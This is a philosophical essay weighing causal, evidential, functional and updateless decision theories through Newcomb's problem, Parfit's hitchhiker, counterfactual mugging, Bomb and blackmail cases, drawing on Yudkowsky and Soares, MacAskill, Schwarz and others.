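In the online debate of late 2025, the writer who denied that Clara has a choice on Friday also objected that defenders of FDT and UDT tell her to be a one-boxing agent without telling her how to become one. She could have become one by committing herself before the scan, but the problem doesn't give her that opportunity. She could also have been one all her life, but most people know they haven't been. The writer concluded that the advice tacitly assumes a power to precommit that the problem doesn't grant.

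One reply was that Clara doesn't need to have committed in advance. She can act as though she had made every commitment she should have made, including those she never had a chance to make. On Friday she works out that she would have wanted to commit to taking one box, so she takes one box. Another commenter said he reasons this way about voting and would find it harder to keep commitments if he didn't.

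The reply is right that Clara needs no special power to leave a box on a table. Yudkowsky adds that if the predictor foresees last-minute decisions as well as early ones, people who choose one box at the last minute do just as well as people who committed to it in advance. A follower of CDT will answer that only the people who committed in advance caused the million to be there.

But being able to take one box on Friday is different from being able to acquire, on Friday, the algorithm that would have led the predictor to fill it. Suppose Clara was a firm two-boxer on Wednesday, and the predictor read her disposition. If the reply persuades her to take one box on Friday, she will probably find it empty and leave with nothing. The box will be full only if the predictor foresaw that she would change her mind. The reply also gives a follower of CDT no reason to act on a commitment she never made,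 since she still expects to get $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

### A CDT agent that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky calls a decision algorithm "reflectively inconsistent" if an agent that uses it wishes she had a different one, and he argues that CDT is reflectively inconsistent in Newcomb's problem. A computer program that follows CDT might be able to replace its own code. If it considers the problem before the predictor examines it, rewriting itself to take only the opaque box will cause the predictor to fill that box. If it first considers the problem when the boxes are already in front of it, it will take both.

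The program doesn't have to be sure that it will ever meet a predictor. If rewriting costs $100 and would gain it $799,000 in Newcomb's problem, the rewrite is worth the cost when the chance of facing the problem is above about 1 in 8,000. (Yudkowsky grants that an agent might value its way of thinking so highly that no reward would persuade it to change.)

However, CDT wouldn't choose a successor that always takes one box. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an online encyclopedia entry, describes the successor it would choose. Suppose the program rewrites itself at noon on Monday. One predictor copies its code on Wednesday. Another copied the code on Sunday and uses that copy to work out what the program will turn itself into and what the new version will do. Let p be the chance that the second predictor fills the box.

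| | Code copied on Wednesday | Code copied on Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| Successor takes one box | $900,000 | p × $1,000,000 |
| Successor takes both | $101,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

The choice of successor on Monday can affect what the first predictor finds on Wednesday, so CDT favors a successor that takes one box there. The choice can't affect a copy made on Sunday, so p is the same in both rows of the last column and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. The best successor under CDT therefore takes one box if the predictor's information comes from after noon on Monday and both boxes if it comes from before then. Even a predictor that made its forecast on Friday would face a successor that takes both boxes if it used Sunday's copy.

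This holds even if the second predictor is perfect. It will foresee both the rewrite and the successor's two-boxing and leave the box empty, so the successor will get $1,000. According to Arbital, any programs the successor creates will have the same cut-off at noon on Monday.

Meacham points out that even a person who can bind herself would take both boxes if she followed CDT and the predictor made its forecast before she was born, because nothing she binds herself to do can affect the forecast. He discusses a principle, which he finds in the work of Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. The principle doesn't cover CDT's low winnings in this case, since agents who can bind themselves get them too. Meacham rejects the principle anyway. He compares it to defending CDT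 by assuming that people can always randomize, which changes the problem and leaves open what people who can't randomize should do.

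## Judging whether a good algorithm makes each of its acts rational

Suppose Clara has a one-boxing algorithm when the predictor scans her, but nothing binds her to it. On Friday she works out that she would still get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Ben wants her to take one box anyway, and he argues as follows:

1. A one-boxing algorithm is the best one for Clara to have.
2. It prescribes taking one box now.
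3. So taking one box now is rational.

If the predictor reads algorithms, a follower of CDT can accept lines 1 and 2. But line 3 follows only if an act is rational whenever the best algorithm prescribes it, and she sees no reason to believe that.

### Keeping to a good disposition or plan

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argued that an act is rational if it comes from a rational disposition. He compared people who always do what benefits them most at the time with people who keep their agreements as long as the others involved will do the same. If people can tell the two kinds apart, even imperfectly, they will make beneficial agreements with the second kind and avoid the first. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to be disposed to keep such agreements, and therefore rational to keep one even when breaking it would bring a greater benefit.

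McClennen reached a similar conclusion about plans. In the cooperation game that Yudkowsky takes from him, the second player could get 4, instead of 3, by exploiting a first player who has cooperated. If he always picks the best act available, the first player will foresee this and protect herself, leaving him with 2. McClennen called people "resolute" if they adopt a plan and then let it settle what they do later. A resolute second player whom the first player trusts gets 3. On McClennen's view, he isn't making a mistake when he passes up the 4, because without his resolve he would have got only 2.

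The choosers in Gauthier's and McClennen's accounts form their disposition or plan before the other party acts. If Clara first hears of the boxes on Friday, she has no such plan to keep. FDT is meant to give her a reason to take one box anyway.

### How FDT and UDT choose

Philosophers can find FDT in a journal article by Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, and Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, spell out the procedure. A follower of FDT regards her decision as the output of a mathematical function, which turns her beliefs and goals into an act. If the predictor has simulated Clara, she would reason on Friday in these steps:

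1. Make a model of the situation that includes the boxes, the forecast, her act and the output of her decision function.
2. Suppose that the output is "one box". Change everything in the model that depends on this output, and leave the rest alone. Her act depends on it, and so does the forecast, because the predictor worked out the same function on Wednesday.
3. Calculate the expected payoff, which is $900,000 at 90% accuracy.
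4. Do the same for "both boxes", which gives $101,000.
5. Choose the output with the higher payoff.

EDT gives the same two figures, but FDT treats fewer correlations as relevant. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, calculators that add the same numbers agree because their answers depend on the same sum. But if a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead wouldn't have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. FDT counts only connections like the shared sum. In Susan's smoking problem, the lesion doesn't compute her decision, so under FDT she treats her chance of cancer as the same whether or not she smokes, and chooses to smoke.

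Another of their examples separates FDT from EDT even when the chooser knows herself perfectly. Clara hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor sends her a letter in just two cases, if the house is sound and she will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or if the house has termites and she won't pay. She receives the letter. Given the letter, paying means that the house is sound, so under EDT she pays. But an algorithm that pays leaves the chance of termites the same and loses her $1,000 when the house is sound, because the letter then arrives. So FDT and CDT both recommend refusing.

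Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT gives Clara no reason to change her mind at the last minute and take both boxes. If she knows that she follows FDT, she can be fairly sure that the opaque box is full, which may seem to be a reason to take both. But they answer that to consider taking both, she has to suppose that her function has a different output, and in that case the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left the box empty.

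UDT, a closely related theory, ranks whole policies. A policy lists what the agent will do after each thing she might observe. She calculates how well each policy would do on average, using the probabilities she had before observing anything, and then does what the best policy prescribes for what she has actually seen. Yudkowsky and Soares say they too prefer this version of FDT, though they think it makes a difference only in some problems with several agents.

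MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that earlier probabilities can be out of date. If you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus, surely you shouldn't order avocado because of what you used to expect. Abram Demski, a defender of UDT, replied that the policy that does best on average is "order whichever I turn out to like", which here means ordering hummus. So a follower of UDT does use what she learns. She departs from ordinary advice only when what she would do after an observation affects what happens to her in other possible situations, or how likely she is to make that observation.

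### Three cases in which she knows the outcome

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is such a case. Clara is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city only if he believes that she will then go to a cash machine and pay him $1,000. He can't make her pay once they arrive, but he is good at detecting lies. Yudkowsky and Soares value her survival at $1,000,000 and make the driver 99% accurate. If he is only 90% accurate, an algorithm that pays is worth 0.9 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $899,100. An algorithm that doesn't pay gets her a ride only in the 10% of cases where the driver misjudges her, so it is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000.

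The second case is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. Suppose the predictor fills the large box if it forecasts that Clara would leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. Her best algorithm is to leave the $1,000 if the large box is full and take it otherwise. This averages 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100, while always taking both boxes averages $101,000.

In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives Clara $10,000, but only if he forecast that she would pay him $100 on tails. If it lands tails, he asks her for the $100. The coin has landed tails. At 90% accuracy, an algorithm that pays earns an average of 0.5 × 0.9 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,450. One that refuses earns an average of 0.5 × 0.1 × $10,000 = $500.

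| | Best act in the moment | Gain from that act | Best algorithm | Average with best algorithm | Average with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker, safely in the city | Keep the money | $1,000 | Pay the driver | $899,100 | $100,000 |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Take both | $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 if the large box is full | $900,100 | $101,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging, tails | Refuse | $100 | Pay on tails | $4,450 | $500 |

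In the standard problem, a one-boxer can use EDT to defend the choice, without inferring that the act is rational from the fact that the algorithm is good. But in the three cases here, Clara already knows whether the driver rescued her, whether the box is full or how the coin landed. Her act can't give her any further evidence about these facts, so EDT agrees with CDT about the best act in the moment. Someone who still thinks she should pay the driver has to appeal to the algorithm, or to something other than the payoffs.

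Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that these are the same problem. The averages in the table support this, since adding $1,000 to each of the hitchhiker's averages gives those for the transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people react to irrelevant features of the stories, such as the horror of dying in a desert or the disloyalty of cheating someone who saved your life. That seems likely, but it weakens the hitchhiker problem as support for FDT. If people would pay out of gratitude, their intuition that the hitchhiker should pay doesn't show that a good algorithm makes its acts rational.

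Counterfactual mugging is the hardest of the three to accept. When Clara pays the driver, she has already had the ride, and when she leaves the $1,000, she is about to collect $1,000,000. But when she pays the $100, she gets nothing, because the coin landed tails and she would have received the $10,000 only if it had landed heads.

Gauthier's test for commitments rules out acting on an intention if you would be better off never having formed it. This separates counterfactual mugging from the other cases. A hitchhiker who pays is better off than if she had never been willing to pay, because the driver would then probably have left her to die. In counterfactual mugging, Clara would be $100 better off if she had never been willing to pay, so Gauthier's test allows her to refuse, but UDT requires her to pay. The verdicts differ because Gauthier's test depends on how things have actually gone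 for her, whereas UDT still gives the heads outcome its original 50% probability.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue from precommitment for leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are full. Followers of CDT and EDT would both bind themselves in advance to leaving it if they could, and if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it should be rational to behave predictably as though you had. Burgess and Halperin agree that binding yourself is rational but deny that this makes it rational to act as though you had, so the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who rejected Ben's argument.

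Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a rational person should never expect information to harm her. A follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the boxes, since she would then take only the large one. This counts against EDT but not against CDT, whose followers would take both boxes with or without a blindfold. They rely mostly on a third argument, that followers of FDT get more of what they want.

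### Rational to be irrational

Parfit thought it could be rational to make yourself irrational. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational and tells the robber to go ahead, and the robber can see that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational because it gave the man the best chance of saving his family, but Parfit didn't conclude that what the man says and does under its influence is rational.

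A follower of FDT could reply that the man needed the drug only to convince the robber. If the robber could already tell that the man would never give in to threats, he would have no reason to make one. Refusing to open the safe would then have been enough, and refusing is not obviously mad. This reply defends the refusal, but Parfit needs only one case in which the best state to be in produces an irrational act, and the drug makes the man do many strange things besides refusing.

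Schwarz (2018), who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal that rejected it, makes a similar point about blackmail in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, someone will reveal a secret that would ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. You know that he is very good at predicting who will pay and that you will never be in this situation again. Under FDT you should refuse, because he rarely blackmails people who would refuse. Schwarz thinks refusing would be insane, because you are already being blackmailed and refusing can't change that.

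Yudkowsky and Soares accept the conclusion. In their version, the blackmailer demands $1,000, and refusing costs $1,000,000. Someone he can rely on to pay loses $1,000, while someone who refuses loses $1,000,000 only if he has misjudged her. Refusing is therefore the better algorithm if he makes that mistake less than once in a thousand times. A follower of FDT would refuse even with the letter in her hand, knowing she is the one in a thousand he misjudged. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

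MacAskill turns this kind of objection into a principle, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If you know for certain what each act will bring you, you should choose the one that brings you the most. FDT violates this principle in his example, Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free, but you can see a live bomb in it that will burn you to death if you take that box. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she expected you to take Right, and you are the last person in the universe, so you have no reputation to protect.

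CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left. An algorithm that takes Left even when Left contains a bomb would almost always find no bomb there and save $100. It does better on average than one that pays, unless burning to death is worse for you than losing $100 trillion trillion.

Demski defends this result. The description of Bomb includes a predictor who is almost never wrong, so it gives the probabilities of other outcomes as well as the one you face, and he thinks it is fair to judge a policy by all of them. He adds that anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to say how people would get into it, and should judge an algorithm by how well it handles that whole process. On this view, followers of FDT handle Bomb extremely well, since hardly any of them see the bomb.

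Another commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out that he doesn't specify what your simulation saw. If it saw no bomb in Left, it would have taken Left, and a correct predictor would have put no bomb there. The bomb would therefore mean that the predictor had made a mistake. The best policy would be to take Left if it is empty and Right if Left contains a bomb, so UDT would recommend the same choice as MacAskill. The example is a problem for UDT only if the simulation saw a bomb.

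That still leaves a version in which UDT recommends burning to death to follow a policy that would have saved $100. Some of FDT's defenders say that a person who finds herself in such an unlikely situation may not be real, only part of a prediction. A commenter quoted beneath Schwarz's essay says this about the victim of blackmail. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. Neal's argument about simulations might give Clara a reason to doubt that she is real if the predictor ran a conscious copy of her. But that doubt would be a reason to act differently under CDT, so she wouldn't need to infer that an act is rational from the fact that a good algorithm recommends it.

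### A standard for acts and a way of deciding

MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares confuse a criterion of rightness with a decision procedure, which moral philosophers keep separate. In chess, you win by checkmating your opponent's king, but you will play badly if that is all you think about, so it's better to follow rules such as not bringing out your queen too early. Similarly, a utilitarian believes that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but she may do more good by following rules such as "almost never lie" than by calculating each time. If one day a lie would have done more good, then by her own standard she was wrong to tell the truth, even though she was following the best rules for her.

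According to MacAskill, CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which procedure would earn an agent the most over her life. An act could then be right because it follows the best procedure, much as some philosophers hold that an act is right if it follows the best set of moral rules. But MacAskill thinks this would make FDT a different kind of theory from CDT, so comparing how much their followers earn wouldn't settle which is correct. He also doubts that FDT is the best procedure for a person, because no human brain could do its calculations at every moment, and he is glad that he mostly follows rough rules of thumb instead.

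His alternative is to apply CDT to everything, so that the best act, algorithm, character or habit is the one with the best expected effects. On this view, as on Burgess's, Clara should commit on Monday to taking one box and then take both on Friday. If she takes only one, she acts irrationally because of an algorithm it was rational to adopt. Similarly, MacAskill says it can be right to defect in a prisoner's dilemma and also right to be someone who cooperates.

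The comparison with chess isn't perfect. A beginner follows the rule about her queen because she can't calculate every line of play, and a player who could calculate them all wouldn't need the rule. Clara has plenty of time on Friday, and her calculation that two boxes pay $1,000 more is correct. She benefits from having a one-boxing algorithm because the predictor responds to it. Honesty is a closer comparison. A person may gain from being honest because people can tell that she is and trust her, and she would gain this even if she were good at working out when a lie would help her.

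Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if a theory of rational choice is correct, using it should be rational by its own standard. By CDT's standard, it is rational to adopt a different theory before the predictor arrives. They compare this to hiding your decision theory textbooks from your daughter in case she adopts the supposedly correct theory and does worse in life. MacAskill answers that which theory you would want her to have depends on what the world is like. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, you would want her to follow any other theory. The utilitarian in his example is in the same position as a follower of CDT, since it may be best by her own standard to stop thinking about that standard, which makes it awkward to live by but not contradictory.

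An agent who cares about more than money can get some of the benefits of a good algorithm without giving up CDT. Schwarz says that if he were designing an agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. Under CDT, a proud man who would rather be ruined than submit to a blackmailer will refuse to pay, and a hitchhiker who hates breaking her word will pay the driver. Such people do well when others can predict them, and their acts are best by their own values. But this can't help Clara in the standard problem, because she is assumed to care only about the money.

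### What counts as the same algorithm

Ben's argument was about the best algorithm for Clara, but FDT sometimes doesn't recommend what the best algorithm for an agent would, as an example from Schwarz shows. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make him miserable, but he would rather exist and be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, his father probably wouldn't have had him. So FDT recommends having children, and the son is miserable. If someone now gave him an algorithm that recommended not having children, he would be happier, and the change couldn't undo his birth. FDT still recommends having children because it also counts what the same function did in his father's head.

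One reader objected that the story is impossible, because if every generation followed FDT, each would have had children only because of the generation before, and the chain would have no beginning. Schwarz replied that he meant the father to be only probably like the son, and that he sees no meaningful sense in which followers of FDT do better in that version.

For an example like this, FDT needs a definite answer to when two people, or a person and a predictor, are computing the same function. MacAskill doubts that there is one. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same there as here, the two calculators are computing different functions, but if it means the opposite, they are computing the same function and writing the answers differently. We can't determine from the machinery alone which is true. So whether Clara should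 take one box or two could depend on how we choose to interpret the predictor's notes.

He also points out that most predictors wouldn't compute her function. A predictor might use only the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. On the most natural reading, FDT then treats the forecast as merely correlated with her choice and recommends two boxes, although one-boxing in Newcomb's problem was supposed to be a reason for accepting FDT. But a two-boxing algorithm is also better for Clara here, as in the earlier example with a predictor that uses age and education. Demski suggested that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept two-boxing in this case. They would then have to give up any argument for FDT that relies on people's feeling that one box is right however the predictor works.

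Step 2 of the procedure raises a further difficulty. If Clara's function gives "one box", it does so as a matter of mathematics, so supposing that it gives "both boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. Schwarz notes that in ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. If the function gave "both boxes", the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain $1,000,000 and a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that they have no general method for working out what depends on a function's output, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They point out that mathematicians reason sensibly about what would be true if an unproved conjecture were false, even though the supposition may turn out to be impossible. Clara is in a similar position while she is deciding, since she doesn't yet know her function's output, and this gives some reason to hope that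 a method can be found.

Some critics say that FDT has Clara decide as if she could control the past. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that followers of CDT are no better off in a deterministic world, where only one act is possible and they too have to imagine themselves doing something else. This fairly answers the objection that the function's output is already fixed. But a two-boxer objects instead that her act has effects only after Friday.

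### One theory for both questions

The debate returned to the purpose of decision theory in December 2025, when the post *Does dissolving Newcomb's Paradox matter* described the field's core problem as finding a theory that works generally. The writer who had denied that Clara has a choice on Friday replied that it makes no sense to look for a single theory that does best at both choosing in the moment and being the right kind of agent, and that people on LessWrong often switch between these goals without saying so. The post's writer still thought decision theory should be about which algorithm to implement, but agreed that seeking one theory for both goals "isn't wise".

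They may have agreed too quickly. MacAskill answers both questions with a single theory, which judges acts and algorithms by their expected effects. It gives two answers because becoming a one-boxer on Monday has different effects from taking one box on Friday. FDT is also a single theory for both questions, and in Newcomb's problem it gives the same answer to each if the predictor has simulated Clara. So someone who answers one question still has to argue for an answer to the other, but this doesn't show that we need two theories.

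*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post from July 2026, describes the debate over FDT as an impasse, with both sides refusing to give up deeply held intuitions. Neither side can move the other by appealing to its own standard, because each standard is a good one to use when judged by itself. Suppose that on Friday, with the forecast already made, Clara asks how she should judge her acts. If she judges them by their effects, she will take both boxes and gain $1,000, so using this standard has good effects. If she judges them by the algorithm that produces them, she will take one box, as the best algorithm prescribes, so this standard also does well by its own measure.

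This also limits the argument that a correct theory should endorse its own use. CDT recommends a different algorithm only for future predictions, as with the program that rewrites itself. A two-boxer who thinks that what is rational can change between Monday and Friday will expect CDT to do this.

### What could break the tie

We can't judge by earnings alone whether a good algorithm makes each of its acts rational, because followers of CDT and FDT count earnings differently. Schwarz points out that anyone who has received a blackmailer's letter, or sees two full boxes, does better by following CDT. A follower of FDT does better if we also count how rarely she gets the letter and how often she finds the box full. Yudkowsky and Soares want to count only fair problems, but they admit they can't yet define fairness precisely. For example, suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT follower and fines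 anyone who does the same as the copy. The FDT follower will always pay the fine, while others may escape it. This seems unfair to her, although the fine depends only on what people do.

An argument from premises both sides accept would have a better chance. One way to find such premises is to ask why we judge acts by their effects. Someone might hold that we do so only because, in ordinary problems, people who choose this way get more of what they want. If so, the reason disappears when a predictor rewards people for choosing differently. A two-boxer would reply that this reverses the explanation, because we care about effects as all that an act can add to the world, and people who choose by effects usually prosper for that reason. To settle this, someone would have to show whether the success of choosing by effects explains our reason for doing it, or the reverse, without assuming that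 the rational act is the one that successful people perform.

Another approach is to show that a theory's recommendations are bad by the chooser's own beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares try this against CDT. In their example, Death tells Clara, who is in Damascus, that he will come for her tomorrow. He perfectly predicts whether she will stay or flee to Aleppo, and goes to that city. Someone then offers to sell her a truly random coin for $1. If she lets the coin decide, she has a 50% chance of escaping Death, and she values her life at $1,000,000. But CDT requires her to treat Death's location as independent of her choice, so she calculates that one of the two cities already gives her at least a 50% chance. She therefore doesn't buy the coin, although she fully believes that she will die without it.

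A follower of CDT can find this example troubling without thinking that Death's accuracy is unimportant, so it is more promising than another comparison of winnings. But Schwarz, who has written separately about a similar case, doesn't accept that it counts against CDT, and says he knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a problematic verdict. Even if the example refuted CDT, it wouldn't establish that the best algorithm always prescribes the rational act. A one-boxer would still need to defend FDT's advice in Bomb.

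A good account of when two processes compute the same function could settle part of the dispute. Schwarz observes that Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes write as if the predictor would have filled the box if Clara were to take only that box. If this claim were true in the sense that followers of CDT already care about, they would have to take one box too, and nobody would need to infer that an act is rational from the fact that a good algorithm produces it. Schwarz thinks the claim is false on its most natural reading, especially if the predictor is fallible and Clara can see that the box is empty.

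No such account could help with counterfactual mugging. Even if the predictor's forecast depends on what Clara decides now, the coin toss doesn't, and it came up tails. She can't get the $10,000, so only the $100 is at stake. If paying it is rational, that must be because paying was a good policy to have before the toss.
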